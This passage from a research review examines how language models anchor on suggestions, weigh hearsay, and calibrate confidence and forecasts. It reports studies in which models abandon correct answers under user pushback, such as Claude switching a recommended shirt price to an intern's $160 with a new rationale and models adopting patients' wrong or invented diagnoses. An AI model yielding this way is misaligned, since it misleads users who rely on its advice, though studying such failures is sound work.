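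The clearest mistake appeared when the suggestion came after Claude had recommended a price on its own. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added that someone had suggested a different one. Claude adopted the suggested price exactly in 97.5% of these conversations, compared with 14.8% of runs in which a suggestion of $78 came with the original request. The source hardly mattered (94.8% for an intern, 99.8% for McKinsey). In one conversation, Claude recommended $48, was told that an intern had suggested $160, and switched to $160 with a new argument that the shirt belonged among luxury products.

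GPT-5.4 Mini held its position better, adopting the higher suggestion of $70 in 32.1% of conversations after one challenge. The rate still depended on the source of the suggestion, at 15.2% for an intern and 67.0% for McKinsey. When the user pressed for up to five rounds, Claude accepted $160 in 83.4% of conversations and GPT never did.

Claude gave an intern's suggested price more weight after making its first recommendation than before, though the suggestion contained the same information both times. The two weights can't both be right, whatever the correct price is. A user who objects after reading a recommendation may be revealing something new, but surely not enough to make an intern's opinion almost decisive. Every challenge repeated the suggested price and its source, so we don't know how much "Are you sure?" would change the recommendation by itself.

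### Hearsay and fact

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a simpler distinction, between learning something and hearing that someone said it. In his example, someone sees wet ground and open umbrellas, infers that it has rained, and then hears about a water-splashing festival nearby. The news should make rain seem less likely, but it should have a smaller effect if it is only a rumour.

In the experiment, models read a short description of a scene and gave the probability that a statement about it was true. In separate conversations, they also read a sentence that a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. This sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

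Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The extra sentence moved the probability in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average when it was presented as something learned. Presenting it as something "someone said" reduced that movement in 13 of the 15 configurations by 2 to 9 points, or about a tenth to just over a third of the original movement. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where any reduction was too small to establish, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

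Most models therefore give hearsay less weight than fact, but we can't tell whether they discount it enough. Each sentence had an expected direction, but Jhang doesn't say how far the probabilities should have moved. The hearsay also comes from "someone" with no track record, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would trust a reliable speaker more than an unreliable one.

Some results suggest that the models did something other than judge the speaker's reliability. Several models moved in the wrong direction more often when given hearsay, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which did so in 11.7% of cases, up from 9.2%. The discount also depended on whether the hearsay supported or opposed the statement. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, supporting hearsay raised the statement's probability by 4.7 points, compared with 14.4 for a fact, while opposing hearsay had as much effect as a fact. GPT-6.1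 Sol mostly discounted opposing hearsay. The unnamed speaker was equally reliable in both cases, so a model weighing reliability would have little reason to treat them so differently. However, Jhang presents this breakdown as exploratory and didn't test it for significance.

### Suggested diagnoses

In medicine, the anchor is often a diagnosis that someone has already proposed. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how early labels and first impressions can mislead doctors, but notes that a well-founded base rate (how often a disease occurs among similar patients) can be a useful starting point.

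*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) varied how far a patient's suggestion was from the truth. Nine models each read 1,391 written cases and listed the five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and pushed back for three turns without adding any symptoms or test results. In most versions, the patient insisted on a particular explanation, which could be the correct diagnosis, a plausible wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or a made-up disease such as "Vorliera syndrome".

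When the suggestion was plausible but wrong, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Eight of the nine adopted the suggestion less often when it was further from the truth, so they took some account of its content. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 10.7% of the plausible wrong diagnoses and none of the invented ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted 15.7% of the plausible ones and 2.8% of the invented ones. An invented disease deserves no more weight than a number from a wheel of fortune, but Gemma-3-27B, an open model, accepted such suggestions half the time.

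When a patient claimed to have a rare disease and complained that doctors had always dismissed it, the models adopted the patient's wrong suggestions 43.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three types of patient. One of those three reported that several other AI systems had reached a different diagnosis, which is arguably better evidence than a complaint about being dismissed.

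Much of this must have been a reaction to disagreement rather than anchoring. When a patient expressed doubt but named no other diagnosis, the models had nothing to move toward, yet they still changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Some of Claude's reversals in the pricing study may also have been reactions to disagreement. On exam-style cases, three turns of pressure toward a plausible wrong diagnosis lowered the models' accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points.

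A patient's biased beliefs seem to reduce a model's accuracy more than conversation alone does. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared six models on single questions, ordinary consultations and consultations in which the simulated patient voiced biased beliefs. Accuracy differed by at most six points between single questions and ordinary consultations, but fell markedly when the patient voiced biased beliefs.

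Manoranjan and colleagues report adoption rates only for wrong suggestions. A model that never adopted a patient's suggestion would score perfectly on that measure but would also reject correct ones. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a user's stated role affects whether a model gives in. A user made a false medical claim to one of five open models while posing as a physician, a medical student, a nurse or a layperson. When the claim challenged an answer the model had already got right, the model gave in 9.0% of the time to supposed physicians, 8.2% to medical students, 5.8% to nurses and 5.1% to laypeople. Giving physicians more weight than laypeople is reasonable if users' stated roles can be trusted, but it is hard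 to justify giving medical students more weight than working nurses.

A claim that cited several fake sources succeeded more often than one with no source when it appeared in the user's first message (3.1% against 2.0%), but less often when it challenged an earlier answer (5.7% against 8.7%). One possible explanation is that the models spent more of their written reasoning checking the evidence when they had already answered. Overall, the models gave in more often after answering than before (7.0% against 2.5%), as Claude did in the pricing study. However, Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier study that drew on the same collection of questions, found the reverse.

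Repetition is a cleaner test because repeating a fact adds no evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compared models that read a clinical finding twice with models that read irrelevant text instead. Their next diagnoses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, though some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

Models can also give later evidence too little weight. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on emergency triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. The models judged urgency at five points in the nurse's conversation with the patient. They did no better with the full conversation than with only the chief complaint, the patient's opening account of what was wrong.

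## Are models too sure of their own answers?

Most language models are, on average, too sure of their own answers, though how much depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Some of the newest models understate their confidence. This matters for advice because a model's stated confidence is often the only sign of reliability a user gets.

### A preregistered test of eleven models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on six sets of questions. The researchers registered most of their analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick a flattering one afterwards. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points.

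The gap varied widely between question sets. These are averages of the study's results for the eleven models:

| Question set | Correct | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
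| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

These results average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy when weighted by the number of questions. Both figures are lower than the published ones, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is again nine points.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it also appeared in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects. The same set can be easy for one model and hard for another. Four of the eleven models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was 15 points underconfident on them. The other seven each solved between 29% and 45%, but their average stated confidence ranged from 64% to 90%.

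### Predicting an age at death

Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical task is to guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die. The model must also give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower margin makes the same question harder.

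The true probability comes from the US government's life tables, which give the chance that a person of each age and sex dies within the year. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the probability that it is right is

P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Suppose half of 25-year-old men reach 80 and 6% of those die before turning 81. Age 80 then adds 0.5 × 0.06, or 3 percentage points, to the total. Because every answer has a known probability of being right, the researchers can compare it directly with the stated confidence and don't need to wait for anyone to die.

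With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. They were hardly any better at guessing ages. Reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time and chat models 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time. Most of the difference was therefore in how well the models judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3, an old chat model, gave confidence levels that barely changed with the difficulty of the question. They averaged 80%, although its guesses were right 53%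 of the time.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. Strong evidence of this appeared in the written reasoning for about 70% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. Those two had calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.063, lower than any chat model's, so memorisation doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average in the supplied answers, but only 52% of them were correct. This was the worst calibration of any model on that set.

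### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

A perfectly calibrated model can still show the hard-easy effect if it can't reliably distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, the other half are hard and it gets 50% right, and it classifies questions of each kind correctly three times out of four. It will then get 80% of the questions it classifies as easy right, and 60% of those it classifies as hard. If it reports those figures as its confidence, it is calibrated, but its average confidence is 75% on the easy questions, which is too low, and 65% on the hard ones, which is too high.

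Three quarters of the questions that look easy are easy and the rest are hard, so the model gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80% of them right. By the same calculation, it gets 60% right among those that look hard. If its stated confidence is 80% for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

The questions that are really easy look easy three quarters of the time, so the model's average confidence on them is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75%, which is 15 points too low. On the really hard ones it is 65%, which is 15 points too high. These errors occur because the model's information about difficulty is noisy, which makes its confidence vary less than its accuracy, and not because the model is overconfident in general.

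In this example the errors cancel, and average confidence equals average accuracy at 70%. Noise produces overall overconfidence only when a test has more hard questions than the model's confidence allows for. Michael and colleagues think this accounts for part of their nine-point gap. They suggest another part comes from models failing to detect that they lack relevant facts.

The example fits trivia better than it fits LifeEval, where the margin stated in each question shows exactly how hard that question is. A model that used the margin properly would be well calibrated at every margin, so the chat models' failure to lower their confidence enough is a real error, though noise in turning a margin into a probability may contribute to it.

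### Newer models

All eleven of these models are now old, and results for their successors differ sharply between developers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked recent models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. These are the results on public texts, leaving out refusals:

| Model | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% |
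| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% |

The task was hard for every model, but the two Claude models were underconfident, so the hard-easy effect is not universal. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, its answer was right 86.6% of the time.

OpenAI's models seem to have become less overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match anonymous writing samples to descriptions of their authors. GPT-4o was 86% confident and 25% correct, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 64% confident and 63% correct. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which removed some cases it might have gotten wrong. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never declined. It was among the most confident models but had the lowest accuracy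 when it saw the samples without extra information.

So newer models are not necessarily well calibrated, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same among 15 slightly older models in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

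High confidence can also look like good calibration if a test is easy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated, with 97.9% confidence and 97.1% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident (97.8%) but only 84.3% accurate. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated 89.3% confidence.

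Some researchers compare overconfidence in models to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, base the comparison on tests of four models. The weakest, Kimi K2, was 95.7% confident but only 23.3% accurate. Their data look unreliable. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, so the scoring program probably misread many of its answers. They also report that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence scores had a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41, but scores between 0 and 100 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or about 35.

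The largest recent overestimate came when a model predicted its own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were flawed. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the remaining 87, but it settled nine (10.3%) over the next three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

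Choosing its own problems doesn't explain the model's overconfidence, because a calibrated model would still have settled at least half of the problems it rated at 50% or more. Its probabilities were useful for ranking, however, so a mathematician could have used them to decide which conjectures to try first, though not to estimate how many proofs to expect. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

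### Ranges that are too narrow

Models also show overprecision when they give ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), the main early study, tested three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave ranges in whole powers of ten, and their 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. This is close to the 68% that Plous cites for people's 98% ranges, though the questions were different.

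Asking for a higher confidence level did little to increase how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90%, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it were using only part of its own probability distribution at a time. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a 99% range drawn from it covers 0.99 × 65% = 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% range covers 59%. This roughly fits the data, but the researchers present it as an assumption and don't test it directly.

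Ranges were also built from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned internally to each power of ten. The 90% ranges contained the answer 85% of the time, and the 99% ranges contained it 90% of the time. The model's internal probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Opus 4.5 (42.6%) did far better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (9.5%), but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. The wording may have exaggerated the problem, because a prompt that asks for a percentage and its "95% confidence interval" could lead a model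 to give a survey's margin of error, which is much narrower than the model's own uncertainty.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking for prediction intervals. Eleven models estimated 1,000 quantities, such as the silver shortage in 2025, and could search news articles published before the values were known. Their 90% ranges contained the outcome between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time, and newer models from the same developer generally did better. For quantities between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the outcome more than 80% of the time, but for quantities above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time. When the prompt left out the 90% target, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the outcome fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, so a range without a stated level deserves even less trust.

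A model's ranges could contain the truth every time if they were absurdly wide, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use an interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, measured in logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate. GPT-5.1's ranges contained the outcome almost as often as GPT-5.4's (74.6%) but had a better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide and still missed 32% of outcomes, which is a worse problem than narrow ranges.

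A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. *CausalDS* (2026) separated these two causes for twelve models that analysed data and estimated the effect of one variable on another. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and 72% of the ranges that missed were reasonably centred but too narrow.

### Confidence in a model's "own" answer

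A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Chat software labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to present the same answer to a multiple-choice question either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

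All six open models tested were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave it as a percentage, 27 when they chose from a scale of words running from "very low" to "very high", and 16 when researchers measured the internal probability of the word "true". The corresponding increases for GPT-5.2 were 11, 22 and 8 points.

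The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three of every four "own" answers were wrong and the label gave no clue to which option was correct. Trusting one's own answer can be sensible when a good model has chosen it, because such answers are right more often than random picks, but that reason didn't apply here. The extra confidence made calibration worse. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, depending on the method. With maths problems and open-ended questions, the effect was smaller on average but still present in most tests.

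A model may overrate its own answer when nobody disagrees and still abandon it under pressure. This finding therefore may not conflict with the pricing study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always dropped its own recommendation when a user suggested another price. The user messages in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study contained only a question with an answer attached, and the users didn't object or insist.

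The same study measured how instruction tuning affects calibration. Based on the models' internal probabilities for the four options, the average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions given the same plain prompt. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.22, so most of the increase came from the training. The tuned models were also slightly more accurate. One likely cause of the worse calibration is that training rewards confident answers and guesses.

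Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying a model's question and answer into a new user message and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining and lowered the calibration error by between 10 and 26 percentage points on average, depending on how they measured confidence. It is only a partial fix, because confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%. The two prompts also differ in wording as well as in the label on the message, since one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". For models that already understate their confidence, such as Fable 5.2 on the authorship task, lowering it further would probably make calibration worse.

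### How users read confident language

Most AI advice comes without a stated probability, so users have to infer a model's confidence from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. Participants read a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's internal probability.

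With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates were generally too high and much less well calibrated than the internal probabilities. The hard-easy effect may again explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. But the explanations also conveyed little of the information that the internal probabilities contained about which answers were right. When one answer was right and another was wrong, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time.

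In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident, which is reasonable if the wording reflects the model's actual confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent answer can therefore make a user overconfident even if the model never claims to be certain.

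Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at spotting wrong answers. This was a simulation using existing responses, and the researchers chose the cut-off points to fit the data, but it suggests that matching the wording to the internal probability would help.

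Honest wording did not improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most of them had no expertise in the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one without another source to check.

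## Are forecasts of real events too extreme or too cautious?

In the studies so far of how language models forecast real events, single forecasts made without access to news were too extreme, while combined forecasts from a system that searched the news were too cautious. The studies also measured confidence in different ways, which makes them seem to disagree more than they do.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

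When a model is 70% sure of its answer to a trivia question, the answer is already right or wrong, and the uncertainty comes only from gaps in the model's knowledge. A future event may also involve uncertainty that nobody can yet resolve. Even an excellent forecaster might give a football team a 60% chance of winning, so a forecast near 50% isn't necessarily too cautious.

The scales also differ. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the probability that the model's chosen answer was correct. On a yes-or-no question, that confidence runs from 50% to 100%, because a model that thinks "yes" is less than 50% likely should answer "no". An event's probability runs from 0% to 100%, and a forecast of 10% amounts to 90% confidence in "no".

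To draw a calibration curve, researchers group events with similar forecasts and plot the share that happened in each group against the group's average forecast (*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, 2026). Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If forecasts are too extreme, the curve is flatter, and events given 10% might happen 20% of the time while events given 90% happen only 80% of the time. If forecasts are too cautious, the curve is steeper, and events given 30% might happen 15% of the time while events given 70% happen 85% of the time.

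The usual vocabulary can be confusing at low probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a model underconfident wherever its calibration curve is above the diagonal, but a forecaster who gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time is too sure that they won't happen.

### Overconfidence on prediction-market questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions about events in October and November 2025, after their training data ended. About 40% of the events happened. The prompt included the question, its rules and an instruction to be calibrated, but no news.

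Nel reports that all five models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 gave forecasts of 90% or more on 104 questions, and only 34% of those events happened.

Much of this apparent failure comes from the scoring. The prompt asked for an answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%, so it must usually have given its confidence in its chosen answer. The benchmark then treated "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. If the event didn't happen, the correct answer counted as a large error. The published totals confirm this, because the "accuracy" figures behind GPT-5.2's calibration curve add up to 121, the number of events that happened, rather than 196, the number of questions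 the model got right.

Nel also reports average confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, which largely avoids the problem. Subtracting accuracy from it gives much smaller gaps:

| Model | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
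| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 27.7% of the time. That error is serious, but the implied gap between confidence and accuracy is about 24 points, compared with the 62 points that Nel reports.

Two of Nel's other conclusions depend on the same mixed figures. The first is that four of the five models did worse than a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance. The second is that extra reasoning harms calibration. That conclusion rests mainly on GPT-5.2's score, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* give some reason to doubt the conclusion. All eight models that ran at two reasoning settings scored better at the higher one, although those scores reflect overall accuracy as well as calibration.

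Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its calibration curve is more reliable. Its 36 forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, but 19% of those events happened. Its 20 forecasts above 90% averaged 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. The forecasts at both ends were too extreme, though both samples are small.

### The evidence for hedging

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), working at the investment firm Bridgewater, reached the opposite conclusion in *AIA Forecaster*. They say that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Their system has several copies of OpenAI's o3 search the news and forecast independently, then combines the forecasts.

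They illustrate this with two of o3's forecasts. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it did. This is a poor example, because o3 had noted that the index rose in about 61% of past months, and one outcome can't show that 60% was too low.

The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The model estimated that the chance of someone breaking the record in any given week was about 0.13%. After noting a possible surprise at the Paris Olympics, it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns. This is clearer evidence of deliberate caution, but it had little effect on the expected score. If the true probability was 99%, forecasting 97% added only 0.0004 (0.02²) to the expected Brier score.

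The better evidence comes from all 498 questions in an early ForecastBench round. Alur and colleagues moved every forecast away from 50% by a fixed formula, which turns 60% into about 67%. The Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same change would be expected to worsen the score of calibrated forecasts, so these were probably too close to 50% on average. The improvement is more convincing because the researchers took the strength of the adjustment from earlier theoretical work instead of choosing it to suit these questions. They found that changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

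The superforecasters seem to have hedged too. Their median forecasts scored best with an adjustment of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system, on a scale where 1 means no adjustment. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to hedge, but that can't explain why the superforecasters' median was also too cautious.

Accuracy rankings don't show whether forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained specifically for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. Metaculus's review of its own tournaments, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), reports that recalibrating the bots' forecasts improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But recalibration can move forecasts toward 50% or away from it, so the improvement doesn't show which error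 the bots were making.

The same review found that 47% of the top 15 prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 limited how extreme their forecasts could be, compared with 29% of the bottom half of the winners. Metaculus's logarithmic scoring helps explain why such limits could improve scores. A forecast of 99% scores about 4 points higher than one of 95% if the event happens, but about 161 points lower if it doesn't. Lowering 99% forecasts to 95% therefore raises the average score unless such events happen more than 97.5% of the time. A bot can benefit from a limit even if most of its forecasts are too cautious, since the limit affects only those near 0% or 100%.

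### Football matches

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts were not consistently too extreme or too cautious. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. They gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, with and without web search.

The researchers averaged the seven models' forecasts from the day before each match, and outcomes happened roughly as often as these averages implied. The average forecast for a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were draws, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high. A sample of 104 matches could easily miss a moderate bias.

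Football forecasters can also look up bookmakers' odds, which are informative anchors. When the models had web search, the share of their explanations that mentioned markets or odds was 60 percentage points higher, and their average Brier score improved from 0.535 to 0.512 (on the three-outcome version, which runs from 0 to 2). Some of the models' good calibration may therefore have come from the bookmakers, but the calibration curves combine forecasts made with and without search, so they don't show how much.

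Each model also rated its overall confidence in its forecast from 0 to 1. The outcome it considered most likely happened in 49.8% of the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the most confident group, while the Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423. Confidence therefore helped to identify the better forecasts, but it may not have added information beyond the probabilities, because a match with a strong favourite is easier to predict and should make any forecaster more confident.

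### Do models overrate good outcomes?

A forecaster might also overestimate the probability of outcomes people hope for. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models for this bias with 60 invented scenarios about matters such as exams, business plans and exercise routines. In one, a student has reviewed the material for an exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The researchers asked each model, in separate prompts, for the probability that the student would pass and the probability that the student would not.

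The probabilities a model gives for success and failure should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama define skew as their sum minus 100. In one pair of answers, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, so its skew was 72 + 20 − 100 = −8.

Fourteen models had a positive average skew, from 4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and the researchers call these models optimistic. They call Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) pessimistic. Each model's average skew had the same sign in five other languages.

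But skew doesn't measure optimism. It is simply the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it stays the same if success and failure trade places. A model that gave 60% to passing and 60% to failing would have a skew of +20, although it overrated failure as much as success. A positive skew means that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions. A trial run with six of the models shows the difference:

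| Model | Average probability of success | Average probability of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro count as optimistic even though they gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4 mini's skew comes from overestimating the probability of both outcomes, but they still classify it as optimistic. A model that always gave success 90% and failure 10% would have no skew, even if those probabilities were unrealistically optimistic. The scenarios are also invented, so the answers can't be compared with real outcomes.

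The skew disappeared on 15 control questions that supplied the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as one stating that a university accepts 25% of applicants. The models can therefore report a known probability consistently. These questions didn't test whether a base rate would improve the models' forecasts when they must adjust it for the details of a case.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested a warning on GPT-5.4, telling it that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asking it to correct for this. The model's average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. The researchers compare this drop of about 3.6 points with the model's skew of 10 and conclude that the warning removed roughly a third of the bias. But a lower average doesn't show that the skew shrank, because the warning could have made the model's two answers more pessimistic without bringing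 them any closer to adding up to 100%.

The same problem affects a smaller test of advice, in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting in ten scenarios. Six had a negative skew, between −13 and −69, meaning that they gave fairly low ratings to the two options combined. The researchers interpret this as caution, which the skew alone does not show.

Post-training affects skew, but the direction differed between the two model families. The chat version had a lower skew than the base model in all five Qwen comparisons and a higher skew in all four Llama comparisons.

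### Why the findings disagree

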